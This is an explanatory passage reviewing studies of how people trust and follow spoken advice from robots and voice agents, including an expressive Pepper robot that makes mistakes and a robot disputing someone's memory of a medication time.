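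Becker and colleagues conclude that natural voices might not lead to over-reliance. That is hard to reconcile with people relying more on a natural-sounding robot that kept giving them wrong advice, unless over-reliance requires greater trust. Natural voices are easier to understand, which should help people notice a hedge or a refusal. But if a pleasant voice makes people more inclined to comply, a hedge in that voice may be less effective than the same words in print at stopping them from following bad advice. The experiment tested neither hedges nor print, so this comparison is also an inference.

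Given enough time, people can judge a voice agent by how helpful it is rather than how it sounds. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023), teams solved a puzzle with a helpful or unhelpful voice agent. The agent's voice did not affect how trustworthy or intelligent people thought it was, and they could tell helpful agents from unhelpful ones. Teams with an unhelpful agent were behind three-quarters of the way through but not significantly behind at the end, possibly because they had learned to ignore it. A resident responding to a gas alarm would not have time to learn this.

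### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

A recent laboratory study found that people do not believe everything a robot in the room tells them, though the corridor experiment might suggest they do. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied people making decisions face to face with a humanoid robot called Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men took part. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact. The rest met one that spoke the same words but stayed still.

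The men chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for one they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper's arguments made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Its influence over the men's decisions fell by more than half.

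Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that trust and influence fell whether or not the robot was expressive, but people reacted differently to the mistakes. With the expressive robot, activity rose in brain regions that people use to judge one another's intentions, and men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, trusted the robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers think that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as faults in a machine. The evidence for this chain of reactions is partly exploratory, and all of it comes from young men.

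The men had picked an answer before Pepper spoke, so they always had an alternative. Pepper's errors were obvious, and the men lost nothing by rejecting them. Under those conditions, they discounted a talking robot in the same room, so a spoken hedge might work about as well as a written one when listeners have time and an answer of their own, though Pepper never hedged. Refusals might work less well from an expressive robot than on a screen if people find them rude and then ignore the robot's good advice too, but this is a guess because the study included no refusals.

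### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

Home robots will often disagree with people about things that neither can easily check. *Who Should I Believe?* showed 176 people a video in which a talking robot reminds someone to take their medicine at 4 p.m., but the person remembers the time as 5 p.m. Of the 166 viewers who chose one of those times, 68% chose the robot's.

In some of the videos, the robot only restated the time, while in others it explained itself by citing its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. Half of the viewers who heard no explanation thought the person had probably made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who heard one. With the explanation, the share who thought someone else had changed the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%.

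The explanation had much less effect on what viewers would do. About 73% chose the robot's time without the explanation and 63% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Following the robot was not clearly wrong, since people do misremember times. But of the 35 viewers who thought the robot was the most likely source of the discrepancy, 16 would still have taken the medicine when it told them to.

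This suggests that people could understand a robot's hedge or limitation statement and still follow its instructions. It doesn't show whether they would do so more often with a robot than with text, because the viewers were looking at a screen and imagining someone else's medicine. In a real kitchen, the person would have the packet, so a robot that has found an unexplained change in its records could hold back the reminder and say, "Someone may have changed this time. Check the label or ring the pharmacist before you take it."
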